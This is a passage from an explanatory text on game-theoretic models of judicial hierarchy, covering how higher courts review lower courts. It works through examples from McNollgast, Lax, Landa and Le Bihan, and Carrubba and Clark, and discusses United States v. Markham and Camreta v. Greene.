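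Spitzer and Talley also suggest that less review is needed when the people who make the initial decisions are politically diverse. Suppose the superior's cut-point is 5 again, and two judges with cut-points 3 and 7 hear each case together. When they agree, the superior agrees with them, so it needs to review only the 40 cases in 100 on which they split. If both judges instead have cut-point 3, they never split. They exclude the evidence in 70 cases, 20 of them wrongly, and the superior can't tell which 20 without reviewing all 70. Spitzer and Talley returned to diverse panels in *Left, Right, and Center* (2011), with a model in which each judge decides strategically how much effort to put into learning about the case.

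### A tolerated range

McNollgast models a superior that deliberately accepts some decisions it dislikes. The model belongs to a line of work that treats higher and lower courts as rivals over policy rather than as a team, and McNollgast cites Cameron (1993), in *New Avenues for Modeling Judicial Politics*, as an earlier example. A decision here is a point between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or a no, and could represent the size of a damages award. The Supreme Court has an ideal point S and announces that it will accept any decision within a distance r of S.

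The Court can tell without a review whether a decision falls outside this range, but it needs a review to find out where the decision lies. It therefore selects as many non-complying decisions as its budget allows, at random, and replaces each with S.

McNollgast illustrates this with three lower courts, whose ideal points are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4. The Supreme Court's ideal point is 0.7, and it can review one decision. Every court's loss is the distance between the final outcome and its own ideal point.

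If the Supreme Court accepts only 0.7, no lower court complies, because each does better by following its own preference and running a one-in-three risk of review than by conceding 0.7 for certain. The Supreme Court's expected loss over the three cases is 0.97.

If the Supreme Court accepts anything from 0.49 to 0.91, the court at 0.4 moves to 0.49. It loses 0.09 by moving, slightly less than the 0.10 it would lose on average by holding out. The other two courts still hold out, and the Supreme Court's loss falls to 0.785.

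If the Supreme Court accepts anything from 0.44 to 0.96, the court at 0.2 also prefers to comply. The court at 0.05 would then be the only one outside the range, and the Supreme Court would be certain to review it, so it complies too. All three courts issue 0.44, and the Supreme Court's loss is 0.78.

The general rule is that a lower court compares two losses. Let d be the distance between its ideal point and S, and p the probability of review if it doesn't comply. Holding out costs it p × d on average, and moving to the edge of the range costs d − r. It holds out if

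d > r/(1 − p).

Courts that disagree moderately with the superior comply, but those that disagree most do not. If the superior accepts a wider range of decisions, more courts comply, but decisions at the edge of the range are further from what it prefers.

The range that gets all three courts to comply also hides the differences between them. When the Supreme Court accepts only 0.7, each court's decision reveals its ideal point. When it accepts 0.44, all three courts make the same decision. The Supreme Court then gets slightly better outcomes but can no longer tell the court that wanted 0.4 from the court that wanted 0.05.

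The range also depends on McNollgast's assumption that the Supreme Court reviews only non-complying decisions. Once all three lower courts comply, the Supreme Court has a review to spare, and it could gain 0.26 by using it to replace any one of their decisions with 0.7. Without the assumption, a lower court could not count on avoiding review by moving to 0.44, so it would have less reason to move there.

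McNollgast predicts that the Supreme Court will widen the range of decisions it tolerates when lower courts decide more cases or when more of their judges hold views outside that range. Politicians who dislike the Court's doctrine can therefore loosen it by adding lower-court judges. Congress substantially expanded the lower courts after the elections of 1800, 1860 and 1932, but McNollgast describes the evidence as "no more than suggestive." If the theory is right, someone who saw the Court tolerate a wider range might wrongly conclude that the justices had changed their minds about the law.

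The theory explains compliance entirely by the threat of review, but Klein and Hume found that appeals judges complied no more often where review was more likely.

### Reviewing the worst offender

Random review does little to restrain the most extreme courts, because a decision far outside the range is no more likely to be reviewed than one just outside it. If the superior could see where every decision lay before using its capacity for review, it could review the one farthest outside the range instead.

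In McNollgast's example, this would make the courts compete to be closer to 0.7, because only the most distant decision will be replaced. If all three issued 0.6, any of them could escape the risk of review by moving to 0.61. The competition ends only when all three issue 0.7, so a single review is enough to discipline them all.

| Policy, with one review for three courts | Decisions issued | Superior's expected loss |
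|---|---|---|
| Accept only 0.7, review one offender at random | 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Accept 0.49 to 0.91, review one offender at random | 0.05, 0.2, 0.49 | 0.785 |
| Accept 0.44 to 0.96, review one offender at random | 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Review the most distant decision | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 |

The superior doesn't have to promise to follow this policy, because the superior would most like to replace the most distant decision anyway. If each review takes effort, the race stops once the remaining distance is too small to justify that effort.

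The lower courts would also do better if they did not compete to move closer to the superior. If all three issued 0.2 and the superior reviewed one at random, their expected losses would be 0.32, 0.17 and 0.23, compared with 0.65, 0.5 and 0.3 when they all issue 0.7. Each would be tempted to break an understanding to issue 0.2, but courts that deal with one another for years might sustain it.

The greater difficulty is that the superior must be able to rank decisions before reviewing them. In McNollgast's model, the Supreme Court cannot do this, so it chooses decisions to review at random. A court that sees only "admit" or "exclude" cannot rank the decisions either, although it can rank the courts that made them. Lindquist, Haire and Songer (2007), in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, found that the Supreme Court allocates its reviews partly by circuit. The Court responded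 to its dealings with each circuit in past terms, the circuit's own rates of dissent and reversal, and conflict between the circuit's goals and its own. A lower court with a good reputation could therefore depart from the superior's wishes in an individual case with less risk of review.

### Letting four justices order a review

Lax argues that the Supreme Court can secure only limited compliance from lower courts, even with complete freedom to choose its cases. He also shows that the rule letting four of the nine justices take a case strengthens the majority, because it makes lower courts comply more. This helps explain why the majority keeps a rule it could abolish, even though people generally assume that the rule limits its power.

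For example, suppose everyone can see the facts of each search. A wrong outcome lowers a justice's utility by the distance between the case and her cut-point, and a review lowers each justice's utility by 1. The median justice, whose vote decides cases, has a cut-point of 5, and four more conservative justices have a cut-point of 6. The lower court has a cut-point of 3 and wants to exclude the evidence from a search at 4.5.

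The median justice wants the evidence admitted, but she would lose only 0.5 from the wrong outcome, so she won't vote for a review. If taking a case required five votes, the lower court could safely exclude the evidence. But the four conservatives would each lose 1.5, so under the rule of four they would take the case, and the median justice would then vote with them to reverse. The lower court foresees this and admits the evidence, so the median justice gets the outcome she wants without a review.

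The four cannot use the rule to impose their own cut-point. If the lower court excludes evidence from a search at 5.2, the median justice will vote to affirm, so the four gain nothing by taking the case.

Lax also shows that justices can gain by concealing their preferences when lower courts are even slightly unsure about them. The median justice might vote to review a minor departure, even though doing so leaves her worse off in that case, so that lower courts think she cares about such departures and comply in later cases. Lower courts then have their own inference problem, because a justice who cares about minor departures may cast the same votes as one who is building a reputation.

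### Why commitment matters

The rule of four lets justices who will want to carry out a review decide to grant it. A superior that acts alone may lack the motivation to review once it expects its subordinates to comply, as in Cameron and colleagues' model. The same problem arises with tax audits. Hirsch and colleagues cite a 1986 article by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde as one of the earliest formal theories of how the threat of a costly audit can deter taxpayers from cheating.

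An inspection game shows the value of a binding commitment. Suppose each of 100 restaurants decides whether to spend $100 a month meeting a hygiene standard. An inspector can visit any of them at a cost of $50 per visit. If she finds a breach, the restaurant must clean up at once and pay a $400 fine to the treasury. She values the harm from an undiscovered breach at $200.

| | Inspector stays away | Inspector visits |
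|---|---|---|
| Restaurant complies | Restaurant loses $100, inspector loses nothing | Restaurant loses $100, inspector loses $50 |
| Restaurant breaches | Restaurant loses nothing, inspector loses $200 | Restaurant loses $500, inspector loses $50 |

A restaurant is indifferent between complying and breaching when the chance of a visit is 100/500, or 20 percent. The inspector is indifferent about visiting when the chance of a breach is 50/200, or 25 percent. If she decides freely each month, then in equilibrium, on average, 25 restaurants are in breach and she makes 20 visits, which lead her to five of the breaches. The other 20 breaches cost her $4,000 and the visits cost $1,000, for a total of $5,000.

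Now suppose she can bind herself to visiting slightly more than 20 restaurants, chosen at random. All 100 restaurants comply, and she loses only a little over $1,000. She makes almost the same number of visits as before, but the restaurants now know that she will keep making them even when she expects to find nothing.

Without commitment, a larger fine does not help the inspector, just as a greater fear of reversal did not help the higher court. If the fine rises from $400 to $900, her total loss stays at $5,000. But if she can commit, the larger fine lets her halve her visits and still have every restaurant comply, so her loss falls to about $500.

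The commitment is hard to keep because the visits uncover nothing month after month, and anyone looking for savings could reasonably propose ending them. She could not show from a clean record alone that the restaurants comply because of the visits.

A superior may also need to commit to holding back, because the power to reverse summarily, without looking at the facts, can lead a loyal lower court to pander, and in Hirsch and colleagues' model it can leave the higher court worse off. Cases in the model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the higher court's loss from a wrong outcome is the distance between the case and the court's own cut-point. Suppose that cut-point is 0.7, and the lower court is equally likely to share it or to be much more liberal. Unless the liberal type raises the cut-point it applies to at least about 0.28, the higher court will prefer to reverse exclusions summarily.

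This pressure makes the liberal type comply more. But if the loyal type panders in cases up to 0.8, the liberal type's cut-point rises only to about 0.29, and the benefit of the extra compliance exactly equals the harm from the pandering. Hirsch and colleagues show that the two effects always cancel when the higher court sometimes reverses summarily. The lower court's decisions also become more informative about the facts, which makes full review less valuable, so the higher court can lose overall.

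The higher court would sometimes do better if it used summary reversal less often. But when it considers an exclusion, it knows that the lower court has not pandered in that case, so it ignores how reversing will affect pandering in general. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that rules or norms restricting summary reversal might therefore help the higher court.

### Overseers who need overseeing

A superior without the time or expertise to check its subordinates can appoint an overseer, but must then make sure the overseer does the checking. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, model this kind of chain, such as the one from voters through legislators and ministers to agency staff.

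At the bottom of the chain, a subordinate chooses how hard to work. The probability of success is effort multiplied by a number, ω, that describes how favourable the conditions are. Each overseer can spend resources to investigate and may then learn both the effort and the conditions. Starting with the lowest, each overseer keeps or dismisses the person directly below. The superior at the top sees only these decisions and whether the policy succeeded, and then decides whether to keep the highest overseer.

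Without overseers, the best the superior can do is keep the subordinate after a success and dismiss it after a failure. If each unit of effort lowers the subordinate's payoff by k, it works hard only if its job is worth at least k/ω. Suppose the job is worth 1 and k is 0.6. The subordinate works hard when ω is 0.8, because the threshold is then 0.75. If ω falls to 0.4, the threshold rises to 1.5 and the subordinate does little, because effort has too small an effect on its chance of keeping the job.

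Landa and Le Bihan find that a single overseer has limited power to improve on this. With two or more, the superior can do strictly better, because it becomes more credible that the subordinate will be rewarded or punished for its effort. The second overseer may learn how hard the subordinate worked, which the superior never does, and can dismiss a first overseer who rewarded luck. However, an overseer is less likely to uncover the facts if the one below failed to find them.

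Further layers of oversight can raise effort again, but only while the highest overseer is uncertain enough about the outcome to investigate. In a simplified example, an overseer keeps a job worth 10 only if the decision to keep or dismiss the subordinate matches the eventual success or failure. Investigating costs 1 and reveals whether the chance of success is 80 or 20 percent. If the two are equally likely, an overseer who guesses is right half the time and one who investigates is right 80 percent of the time. Investigating therefore adds 3 to the expected value of the job, which is more than it costs. If 95 percent of subordinates have the high chance of success, an overseer who always keeps them is right 77 percent of the time. Investigating would raise that to 80 percent, which adds only 0.3, so the overseer does not investigate.

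Landa and Le Bihan also consider what happens if overseers see whether the policy succeeded before they decide whether to investigate. The highest overseer already knows everything the superior will use to judge the decision, so he can choose the action that best protects his job without learning anything about the subordinate's effort. The same reasoning applies to the overseer below him. Nobody investigates, everyone keeps the person below after a success and dismisses that person after a failure, and the subordinate puts in the same effort as it would with no overseers.

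## When the subordinate writes the rule as well as deciding the case

An appeals court that decides a search case also publishes an opinion that states a rule for later cases. A superior that reads the opinion knows more than one that sees only "admit" or "exclude". Carrubba and Clark modelled a subordinate that chooses both the rule and the outcome, and found that it will trade one against the other. By reaching the outcome the superior wants, the subordinate can announce a rule further from the superior's own without provoking a review.

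### The model

Carrubba and Clark put the superior's preferred cut-point at 0 and the subordinate's at L, which is above 0. The subordinate is therefore more lenient with the police and wants to admit some evidence that the superior would exclude. Exclusions go against this known leaning, so admissions are the suspicious decisions. The lower court in Cameron and colleagues' example leaned the other way.

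The subordinate learns the case facts, x, and announces a rule, r, which it must then apply to the case. The superior sees the rule and the outcome but not x. It can leave the decision alone, or it can spend k to learn x, replace r with its own rule and correct the outcome if necessary.

Each court loses the square of the distance between its own cut-point and the rule that ends up in force, so the superior loses four times as much from a rule of 1 as from a rule of 0.5. Each court also gains φ if the case ends with the outcome it prefers. The superior loses k if it reviews the case, and k is smaller in politically or legally important cases, which the superior is more willing to spend time on.

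The subordinate does not dislike reversal in itself. Review hurts it only because the superior replaces its rule and perhaps its outcome. This answers the objection that judges may not mind being reversed as such, though the subordinate still makes concessions only because of the threat of review.

Let b be the probability, in the superior's eyes, that the outcome is right by its own rule. If the superior does nothing, it expects −r² + bφ. If it reviews, it gets φ − k, because the rule moves to 0 and the outcome is sure to be right. It therefore reviews when

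r² + (1 − b)φ > k.

Here r² is the gain from replacing the rule, and (1 − b)φ is the expected gain from correcting the outcome. Solved for r, the condition says that the superior reviews any rule above

√(k − (1 − b)φ).

The outcome affects b. If r is 0 or more, an exclusion shows that x is at least r, and so at least 0, which means the superior would have excluded the evidence too. Then b is 1, and the superior reviews only if r is above √k. An admission shows only that x is below r. The superior agrees with it if x is below 0 and disagrees if x is between 0 and r, so b is less than 1 and the limit on r is lower. The superior may therefore accept a rule when the subordinate excludes the evidence but review the same rule when the subordinate admits it.

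### A subordinate that ignores review

As a benchmark, Carrubba and Clark first consider a subordinate that doesn't care what the superior does afterwards. It announces L in every case. Write G(x) for the probability that the case facts fall below x. After an admission, the superior knows that the facts are below L, so by Bayes' rule

b = G(0)/G(L).

The superior reviews an exclusion if L² > k and an admission if L² + (1 − b)φ > k.

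The paper's appendix gives a different condition for admissions, which appears to contain a slip. It multiplies φ by the probability that the outcome is right, but given the utilities, it should use the probability that the outcome is wrong. It also uses the unconditional probability that x is below 0, rather than the probability given that the subordinate has admitted the evidence.

The slip can change whether the superior should review a decision. Suppose that k = 1, φ = 0.75 and L = 0.8, and that the facts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then b is about 0.63, and the superior gains 0.64 from the rule and 0.27 from the outcome by reviewing an admission. The total of 0.91 is less than the cost of 1, so the superior should not review. Under the printed condition, the total is 0.64 + 0.375, or about 1.02, so the superior should review. The error doesn't affect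 the later results, because their proofs start from the correct condition.

With the same k and φ, the superior reviews a subordinate's admissions if L is above about 0.85 and its exclusions if L is above 1. If L is 2, it reviews every decision and finds the wrong outcome in 48 percent of them.

### How the threat of review shapes the rule

Now suppose the subordinate cares about the final rule and the final outcome. It always prefers to escape review, because a review moves the rule all the way to 0. Its best decision depends on how intrusive the search was. The numbers below are still based on k = 1, φ = 0.75 and facts drawn from a standard normal distribution, with L = 2.

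When a search is very intrusive (x ≥ 1), the subordinate announces a rule of 1 and excludes the evidence. The superior knows that the outcome is right, so it would review only to change the rule. At r = √k = 1, the gain from changing the rule exactly equals the cost of review. The superior would review any higher rule.

If x is somewhat below 1, a rule of 1 would mean admitting the evidence, and the superior would review that decision. The subordinate instead sets the rule equal to x, the highest cut-point that still excludes the evidence. For a search at 0.8, it announces a rule of 0.8. It would prefer to admit this evidence, since 0.8 is far below its own cut-point of 2, but excluding it lets the subordinate set a rule that the superior would not have accepted with an admission.

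For mild searches, the subordinate admits the evidence. If the case facts, x, are below 0, both courts want the evidence admitted, and the subordinate would like to announce a rule close to 1 and have the superior trust the outcome. But a subordinate with a search at 0.5 would then announce the same rule to win an admission that the superior opposes. The superior can't tell the two cases apart, so it would review. In equilibrium, every subordinate with facts below some point announces that point as its rule and admits the evidence. This is a pooling equilibrium in which the case facts are the type that the superior can't see.

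The pooling rule has to lie between two limits. The lower limit is the highest rule that the superior would leave alone even if it were certain that the outcome was wrong. With b = 0, that is √(k − φ) = √0.25 = 0.5. A subordinate would never settle for less, because 0.5 is always safe. The upper limit is the rule at which the superior is indifferent about reviewing when all it knows is that x lies below the rule. It solves

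r² = k − (1 − G(0)/G(r))φ,

which gives about 0.85. The model doesn't predict which rule between these limits the courts will settle on.

The superior never reviews anything in this equilibrium, because the subordinate knows exactly what would provoke a review and stops short of it. If the subordinate doesn't know the superior's review cost, it can misjudge the limit and provoke a review.

In *Judicial Hierarchy and Organization*, Ovádek gives a sentencing example in which the lower court is more liberal than its conservative superior. If the facts are so extreme that almost any rule leads to a harsh sentence, the lower court can write a more liberal rule, because its superior will be satisfied with the sentence.

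### A worked example

Suppose the courts settle on a pooling rule of 0.7. The model covers only one case at a time, so each of the thousand decisions in the table is on a separate legal question.

| Case facts, x | Decisions | Rule announced | Outcome | Who wanted this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 500 | 0.7 | Admit | Both courts |
| 0 to 0.7 | 258 | 0.7 | Admit | Subordinate only |
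| 0.7 to 1 | 83 | Equal to x | Exclude | Superior only |
| 1 to 2 | 136 | 1 | Exclude | Superior only |
| Above 2 | 23 | 1 | Exclude | Both courts |

The subordinate admits the evidence in 758 cases. The superior would reverse 258 of those admissions, or 34 percent, if it knew the facts, but it reviews none of them. From a review, the superior would gain 0.49 by replacing the rule and, on average, about 0.26 by correcting the outcome. The total is less than the review's cost of 1.

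The superior agrees with the outcome of all 242 exclusions. But the rules the subordinate writes in those cases range from 0.7 to 1 and average about 0.95, so on average they are further from the superior's own rule than the 0.7 the subordinate writes in every admission.

The threat of review benefits the superior considerably, even though the superior never carries it out. The superior's average payoff is about −0.03 per case, compared with −0.25 with the benchmark subordinate, whose decisions it has to review one by one.

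The facts of a case can therefore affect the law it produces. The subordinate announces a rule of 0.7 if the first search it reviews is mild, but a rule of 1 if the first is the ransacking of a house. The judges and their preferences are the same in both situations, but later defendants get less protection from the police in the second because the first defendant was treated worse.

A superior can also get worse rules by caring less about outcomes. If φ falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the range for the pooling rule moves up from 0.5–0.85 to 0.87–0.95. Because a wrong outcome now matters less to the superior, it has less reason to review a doubtful admission, and the subordinate can attach a more lenient rule to it. Carrubba and Clark conclude that a lower court has more freedom over the rule when a case matters mainly for its rule than when it matters mainly for its immediate result, such as whether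 the Social Security Act is upheld.

This result arises partly because lowering φ while holding everything else fixed also lowers the total stakes of the case relative to the cost of a review. Carrubba and Clark checked a version in which the weights on the rule and the outcome add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. The result holds in that version only if the cost of a review is low enough. In the original version, φ affects only the admissions. The limit on the rule after an exclusion doesn't depend on φ, because the outcome is already right. In the alternative version, that limit rises with φ, because a superior that cares more about the outcome puts less weight on the rule.

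### Why counting outcomes gives the wrong ranking

A researcher might score each of the thousand decisions by whether the superior would have reached the same outcome. The exclusions would score 100 percent and the admissions 66 percent, even though the rules in the admissions are closer to the superior's. Carrubba and Clark write that "the disposition can actually be inversely correlated with the legal rule".

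The same thing can happen when the researcher compares courts. Suppose two lower courts both have L = 2 and use a pooling rule of 0.6, but the police are rougher in the second court's district, so the facts there have a mean of 2 instead of 0.

| | Milder district | Rougher district |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the superior agrees with | 77% | 94% |
| Average rule announced (superior's is 0) | 0.69 | 0.95 |

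The second court has the same preferences as the first and announces rules further from the superior's, but its outcomes make it look much more obedient. Its cases leave it little choice about the outcome, and it uses the superior's agreement with that outcome to move the rule.

Subordinates with very different preferences can also reach the same outcomes. A moderate subordinate whose own cut-point is 0.7 announces 0.7 in every case, admits the evidence below that point and excludes it above. The subordinate with L = 2 in the worked example reaches the same outcome in all thousand cases, and so would one with L = 50. Even someone who knew all the facts of every case could not use the outcomes alone to tell these subordinates apart.

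The announced rules separate the moderate subordinate from the other two only when the subordinates exclude evidence. All three announce 0.7 when they admit it. When they exclude it, the moderate subordinate still announces 0.7, while the other two announce something higher, up to 1. An observer who wants to find out which subordinate holds the more distant preferences should therefore read the opinions in cases where the superior likes the result, which an auditor looking for wrong outcomes would skip. Even then, the observer can't tell L = 2 from L = 50, because the superior's limit of 1 binds both.

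The inverse relation doesn't hold for every subordinate. A subordinate that ignores review announces L whatever the facts, so its rule is unrelated to its outcomes. The moderate subordinate's rule doesn't vary either. The relation appears when the subordinate anticipates review and its own cut-point lies above the pooling rule, so it can gain from an exclusion. The two districts show that differences between courts also depend on the cases they receive.

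The superior in the model reads every rule and knows that about a third of the admissions are wrong, but leaves them alone because reviewing them isn't worth the effort. Anyone who treats a count of outcomes as a measure of compliance with the superior's rule makes a mistake that the superior does not. Carrubba and Clark point out that studies of compliance, including the one by Cameron and colleagues, have often used outcomes as a stand-in for rules. Klein and Hume's figure of 21 percent noncompliance is also based on outcomes alone, so it gives little information about the rules.

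### A motor home in a driveway

Carrubba and Clark illustrate the trade with the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Markham* (1988). Acting on a tip, FBI agents watched a motor home parked in a private driveway. They smelled marijuana and saw large garbage bags through the windshield. One agent climbed in through a window, and the agents seized several hundred pounds of the drug without a warrant. The court upheld the search, so the prosecution could use the evidence.

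Carrubba and Clark read the opinion as one in which a conservative panel reached a conservative outcome but announced a more liberal rule than it needed to. On their account, the court held that officers should get a warrant if doing so is not an unreasonable burden, but excused them here because this motor home was plainly more of a car than a home. The panel could have simply said that motor homes count as cars. They add that the panel acknowledged the Supreme Court's more liberal views by citing a dissent by Justice Stevens, and that the Supreme Court then declined to hear the case.

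The opinion doesn't support this reading well. Markham argued that the agents needed a warrant because they had time to get one. The Sixth Circuit rejected the argument, reasoning that the exception for vehicles does not depend on whether officers could have obtained a warrant. It cited Stevens's dissent for the fact that the motor home in an earlier case had been parked a few blocks from a courthouse with many magistrates. Stevens had written for three justices in the minority, so his views were a poor guide to what the Court would do.

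That earlier case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Carney* (1985), had already supplied the rule. Police may search a motor home without a warrant if they have probable cause, the vehicle is readily capable of use on the road, and it stands in a place not regularly used for residential purposes. The justices left open whether the rule applies to a motor home that is clearly serving as a residence, for example because it sits on blocks or is connected to utility lines. The panel in Ohio noted that Markham's motor home had wheels, Tennessee license plates and no utility lines, and applied the existing rule. It extended its superior's rule to a private driveway and did not write its own. Schaffer (1989), in *United States v. Markham*, read the decision as expanding the exception for vehicles, which would make its rule more favourable to the police.

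*Markham* is therefore a weak example of the trade, but the disagreement about it shows that a change in a rule is harder to measure than an outcome. The prosecution plainly won, but it takes a close reading to decide whether the rule moved towards the police or away from them, and careful readers have come to opposite conclusions. Researchers who count outcomes are using the more reliable measure.

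The U.S. Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) is a clearer example of a case in which the outcome favored one side and the rule favored the other. A child protection worker and a deputy sheriff had interviewed a nine-year-old girl at her school about suspected abuse by her father, without a warrant or a parent's consent. Her mother sued them. The court of appeals ruled that the interview was unconstitutional, but that the officials owed no damages because earlier law had not clearly established this. Someone counting outcomes would record a win for the officials, but after the opinion, officials throughout the circuit could no longer assume that such interviews were exempt from the usual requirements.

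The officials thought the rule mattered enough to ask the Supreme Court to review a case they had won. The justices usually decline requests from winning parties, but they held that they could generally review such requests from officials, because the rulings are meant to control future conduct. They then found that this dispute was over, since the girl had moved to Florida and was nearly 18. They vacated the part of the lower court's opinion that contained the rule.

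*Camreta* doesn't fit the model exactly. In the model, the rule and the facts determine the outcome, but in *Camreta* the outcome depended on a separate question, whether the law had been clear. The case still shows that someone has to ask for a review, which the model leaves out. Suppose a lower court excludes the evidence under a lenient rule. The defendant may dislike the rule but has won, and the government has lost the evidence but gained a rule that helps it in later cases. Neither has a strong reason to ask the superior to review the rule, so a lower court may have even more room to change it than the model suggests.

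### How much depends on the assumptions

Exclusions carry the more distant rules whichever pooling rule the courts settle on. Whether that rule is 0.5 or 0.85, exclusions carry rules from that value up to 1. The share of wrong admissions changes only moderately, from 28 to 38 percent.

The pooling depends on what the superior would believe if it saw an unexpected rule. When the subordinate admits evidence under a rule of 0.7, the superior thinks the outcome is right with probability 66 percent. For the pooling to hold, the superior would have to put that probability at 34 percent or less if it saw a rule of 0.71. Otherwise it wouldn't review, and every subordinate would switch to the higher rule. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the superior would believe after seeing 0.71, because no subordinate uses that rule in equilibrium.

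There is an argument for such a sudden loss of trust, although it looks arbitrary. A subordinate with facts just above 0.7 has the most to gain from trying 0.71, because it would win an admission that it otherwise has to give up. Those with milder facts would gain only a slightly better rule. A superior that reasons this way will suspect that the unexpected admission is wrong. If the superior instead assumed that any subordinate with facts below 0.71 was equally likely to try that rule, it would not review, and the pooling rule would climb to about 0.85.

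Carrubba and Clark also assume that the superior knows L, but the trade doesn't depend on this. An exclusion under a rule of 0 or more proves that the superior would have excluded too, whatever the subordinate's preferences. If the superior were unsure whether L was 0.7 or 2, both subordinates could still behave as they do in the worked example. But the one with L = 2 would reveal its L whenever it excluded evidence. If a reputation for distant preferences brought more reviews in later cases, it might announce 0.7 in its exclusions too, and the superior could then no longer tell the two apart by their written rules.

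The superior may also be unsure of the subordinate's motive. Kastellec describes a 2015 model by Badawi and Baker with two kinds of trial judge, "legalists" who try to apply precedent and "realists" who follow their own preferences.

The trade depends heavily on the assumption that the subordinate cannot misreport the facts. Carrubba and Clark defend this assumption by arguing that appeals courts usually accept the facts found at trial, and that an outcome at odds with the court's own stated rule would be a serious breach of duty. If the subordinate in the worked example could describe a search as milder than it was without risk, it would announce 0.7 and admit the evidence whenever x was below 2. About 49 percent of its admissions would then be wrong, and the superior still would not find them worth reviewing.

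Placing all cases on one line is a stronger simplification here than in a model of outcomes alone, because the result depends on comparing how far different rules are from the superior's. The parties in *Markham* disagreed about whether it mattered that the agents could have obtained a warrant, which is a separate question from how intrusive the search was. A court could be lenient on one question and strict on the other, and its rule could not then be ranked simply as closer to or further from the superior's. Kastellec describes a 2012 model by Lax in which cases have two relevant facts, only one of which the higher court can easily observe.

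Another objection is that the model has only one lower court. It therefore can't explain why, as Kastellec asks, the Supreme Court would leave a welcome decision alone when it could review the case and extend the rule to every federal court. The objection also applies to unwelcome rules. Suppose all 13 courts of appeals had announced the same rule alongside an exclusion, and a single review would replace it everywhere. The gain from review would be 13r² instead of r², and the highest rule that escaped review would fall from 1 to about 0.28. The subordinates would still make the same trade, but they would gain much less from it.

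## What data can show about why subordinates comply

The lower court in Carrubba and Clark's model keeps its rule close to the higher court's only because the higher court might review it. A real judge might state the same rule because she agrees with it or thinks precedent obliges her to. Her reason matters when the higher court has too many cases to review. Klein and Hume point out that if judges comply mainly out of fear, a higher court controls the law only as long as it can credibly threaten reversal. If they have other reasons, it can expect a good deal of obedience even when the threat is weak.

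### Why a correlation with ideology does not reveal the motive

Comparing judges' ideology with the rules they write doesn't show whether lower courts are ignoring the Supreme Court. Carrubba and Clark show that lower courts further from the Court in ideology write rules further from the Court's whether or not they anticipate review. The table uses the numbers from the earlier worked example, in which the superior's rule is 0 and the courts settle on a pooling rule of 0.7.

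| Subordinate's own cut-point | Average rule if it ignores review | Average rule if it anticipates review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.76 |

The rules move away from the superior's in both columns. The columns are identical at 0.3 and 0.6 because a moderate subordinate can state its own rule without provoking a review.

The columns do differ further down, where the anticipating court's rule levels off. To use that difference, a researcher would need to measure rules and preferences on the same scale. But measures of judges' ideology usually come from their votes or from the politicians who backed their appointment, and nobody knows how to convert such a score into a cut-point for police searches. With rough measures, a researcher would find a positive correlation between rules and preferences in either case.

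Carrubba and Clark apply this point to a 2002 book by David Klein, who studied how appeals courts create rules on questions the Supreme Court has not yet answered. Klein found that judges' sympathy with a rule strongly affected whether they adopted it, and argued that the views they expected the justices to hold did not influence them. Carrubba and Clark reply that judges who anticipate review would also favour rules they like, so the correlation between preferences and rules cannot show that judges ignore the Court.

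### Other reasons to comply

Klein and Hume list several reasons besides fear of reversal why a lower-court judge might comply. She may worry that defiance will damage her reputation with lawyers and other judges, or weaken the court system. She may regard following precedent as part of her job, respect the higher court's authority, or treat its decisions as evidence of the right legal answer. A busy judge might also save time by copying what courts usually do, and would then tend to agree with the Supreme Court without caring whether she did. Or she may share the higher court's preferences.

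Surveys of judges have not settled whether they comply because they fear reversal. Klein and Hume report that appeals judges in a 1981 survey said they cared little about reversal and ranked the Supreme Court's likely response low among their influences. District judges gave similar answers in a 1978 study. But some informed observers, including judges, say that judges dislike being reversed, and a judge who feared reversal might not want to admit it.

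The explanations become easier to separate when something changes.

| Why the judge complies | What should change her decisions |
|---|---|
| She agrees with the superior | A change in her own views |
| She feels bound by precedent | A new precedent, but not a new justice |
| She feels bound to decide as the current superior would | A new precedent or a new justice |
| She fears reversal | A new precedent, a new justice or a change in the chance of review |

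Real judges probably have several of these motives at once, so a study can rule out one of them as the main cause of compliance without showing that it has no effect.

### When the subordinate does not know the cost of review

If the lower court knows the superior's review cost, it can avoid review completely, so that version of Carrubba and Clark's model cannot explain why some cases are reviewed and others are not. In their third model, the cost is either low or high and only the superior knows which. The cost may change after the lower court rules, for example because the Supreme Court's docket fills up or political events make the case more important.

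The lower court knows the probability, p, that the superior's cost is low. It can choose a rule that even a low-cost superior would leave alone, or it can risk review by choosing a rule closer to the one it prefers, which only a high-cost superior would accept.

Suppose the low cost is 1, the high cost is 1.44 and the lower court's own cut-point is 2. In a very intrusive search, where the court excludes the evidence, a rule of 1 is safe, and a rule of 1.2 survives only if the cost is high. The safe rule costs the lower court (2 − 1)² = 1. The risky rule costs it 0.64 if it survives, but 4 if a review moves the rule to 0. The risk is worth taking if

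0.64(1 − p) + 4p < 1,

which means that p must be below about 11 percent.

In the next table, p is set at 5 percent, both courts still value the outcome at 0.75, and the pooling rule is 0.7 for a cautious court and 0.9 for one that takes the risk.

| Case facts, x | Cautious decision | Risky decision | Low-cost superior's response to the risky decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Rule of 0.7, admit | Rule of 0.9, admit | Reviews, keeps the outcome, replaces the rule |
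| 0 to 0.7 | Rule of 0.7, admit | Rule of 0.9, admit | Reviews and reverses |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Rule equal to x, exclude | Rule of 0.9, admit | Reviews and reverses |
| 0.9 to 1.08 | Rule equal to x, up to 1, exclude | The same | Leaves it alone |
| Above 1.08 | Rule of 1, exclude | Rule equal to x, up to 1.2, exclude | Reviews, keeps the outcome, replaces the rule |

Between 1 and 1.08, the lower court stays at the safe rule of 1 because a slightly higher rule would gain it too little to justify the risk.

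The superior affirms in the top and bottom rows for different reasons. In the top row, where x is below 0, it reviews because the admission might be wrong, finds that it was right, and would not have reviewed had it known. In the bottom row, where x is above 1.08, it already knows that the exclusion is right and reviews only to replace the rule. All affirmances in Cameron and colleagues' model are like those in the top row. An observer who assumed that every affirmance meant the lower court had complied would be wrong about the bottom row, where the court complied in outcome but not in rule.

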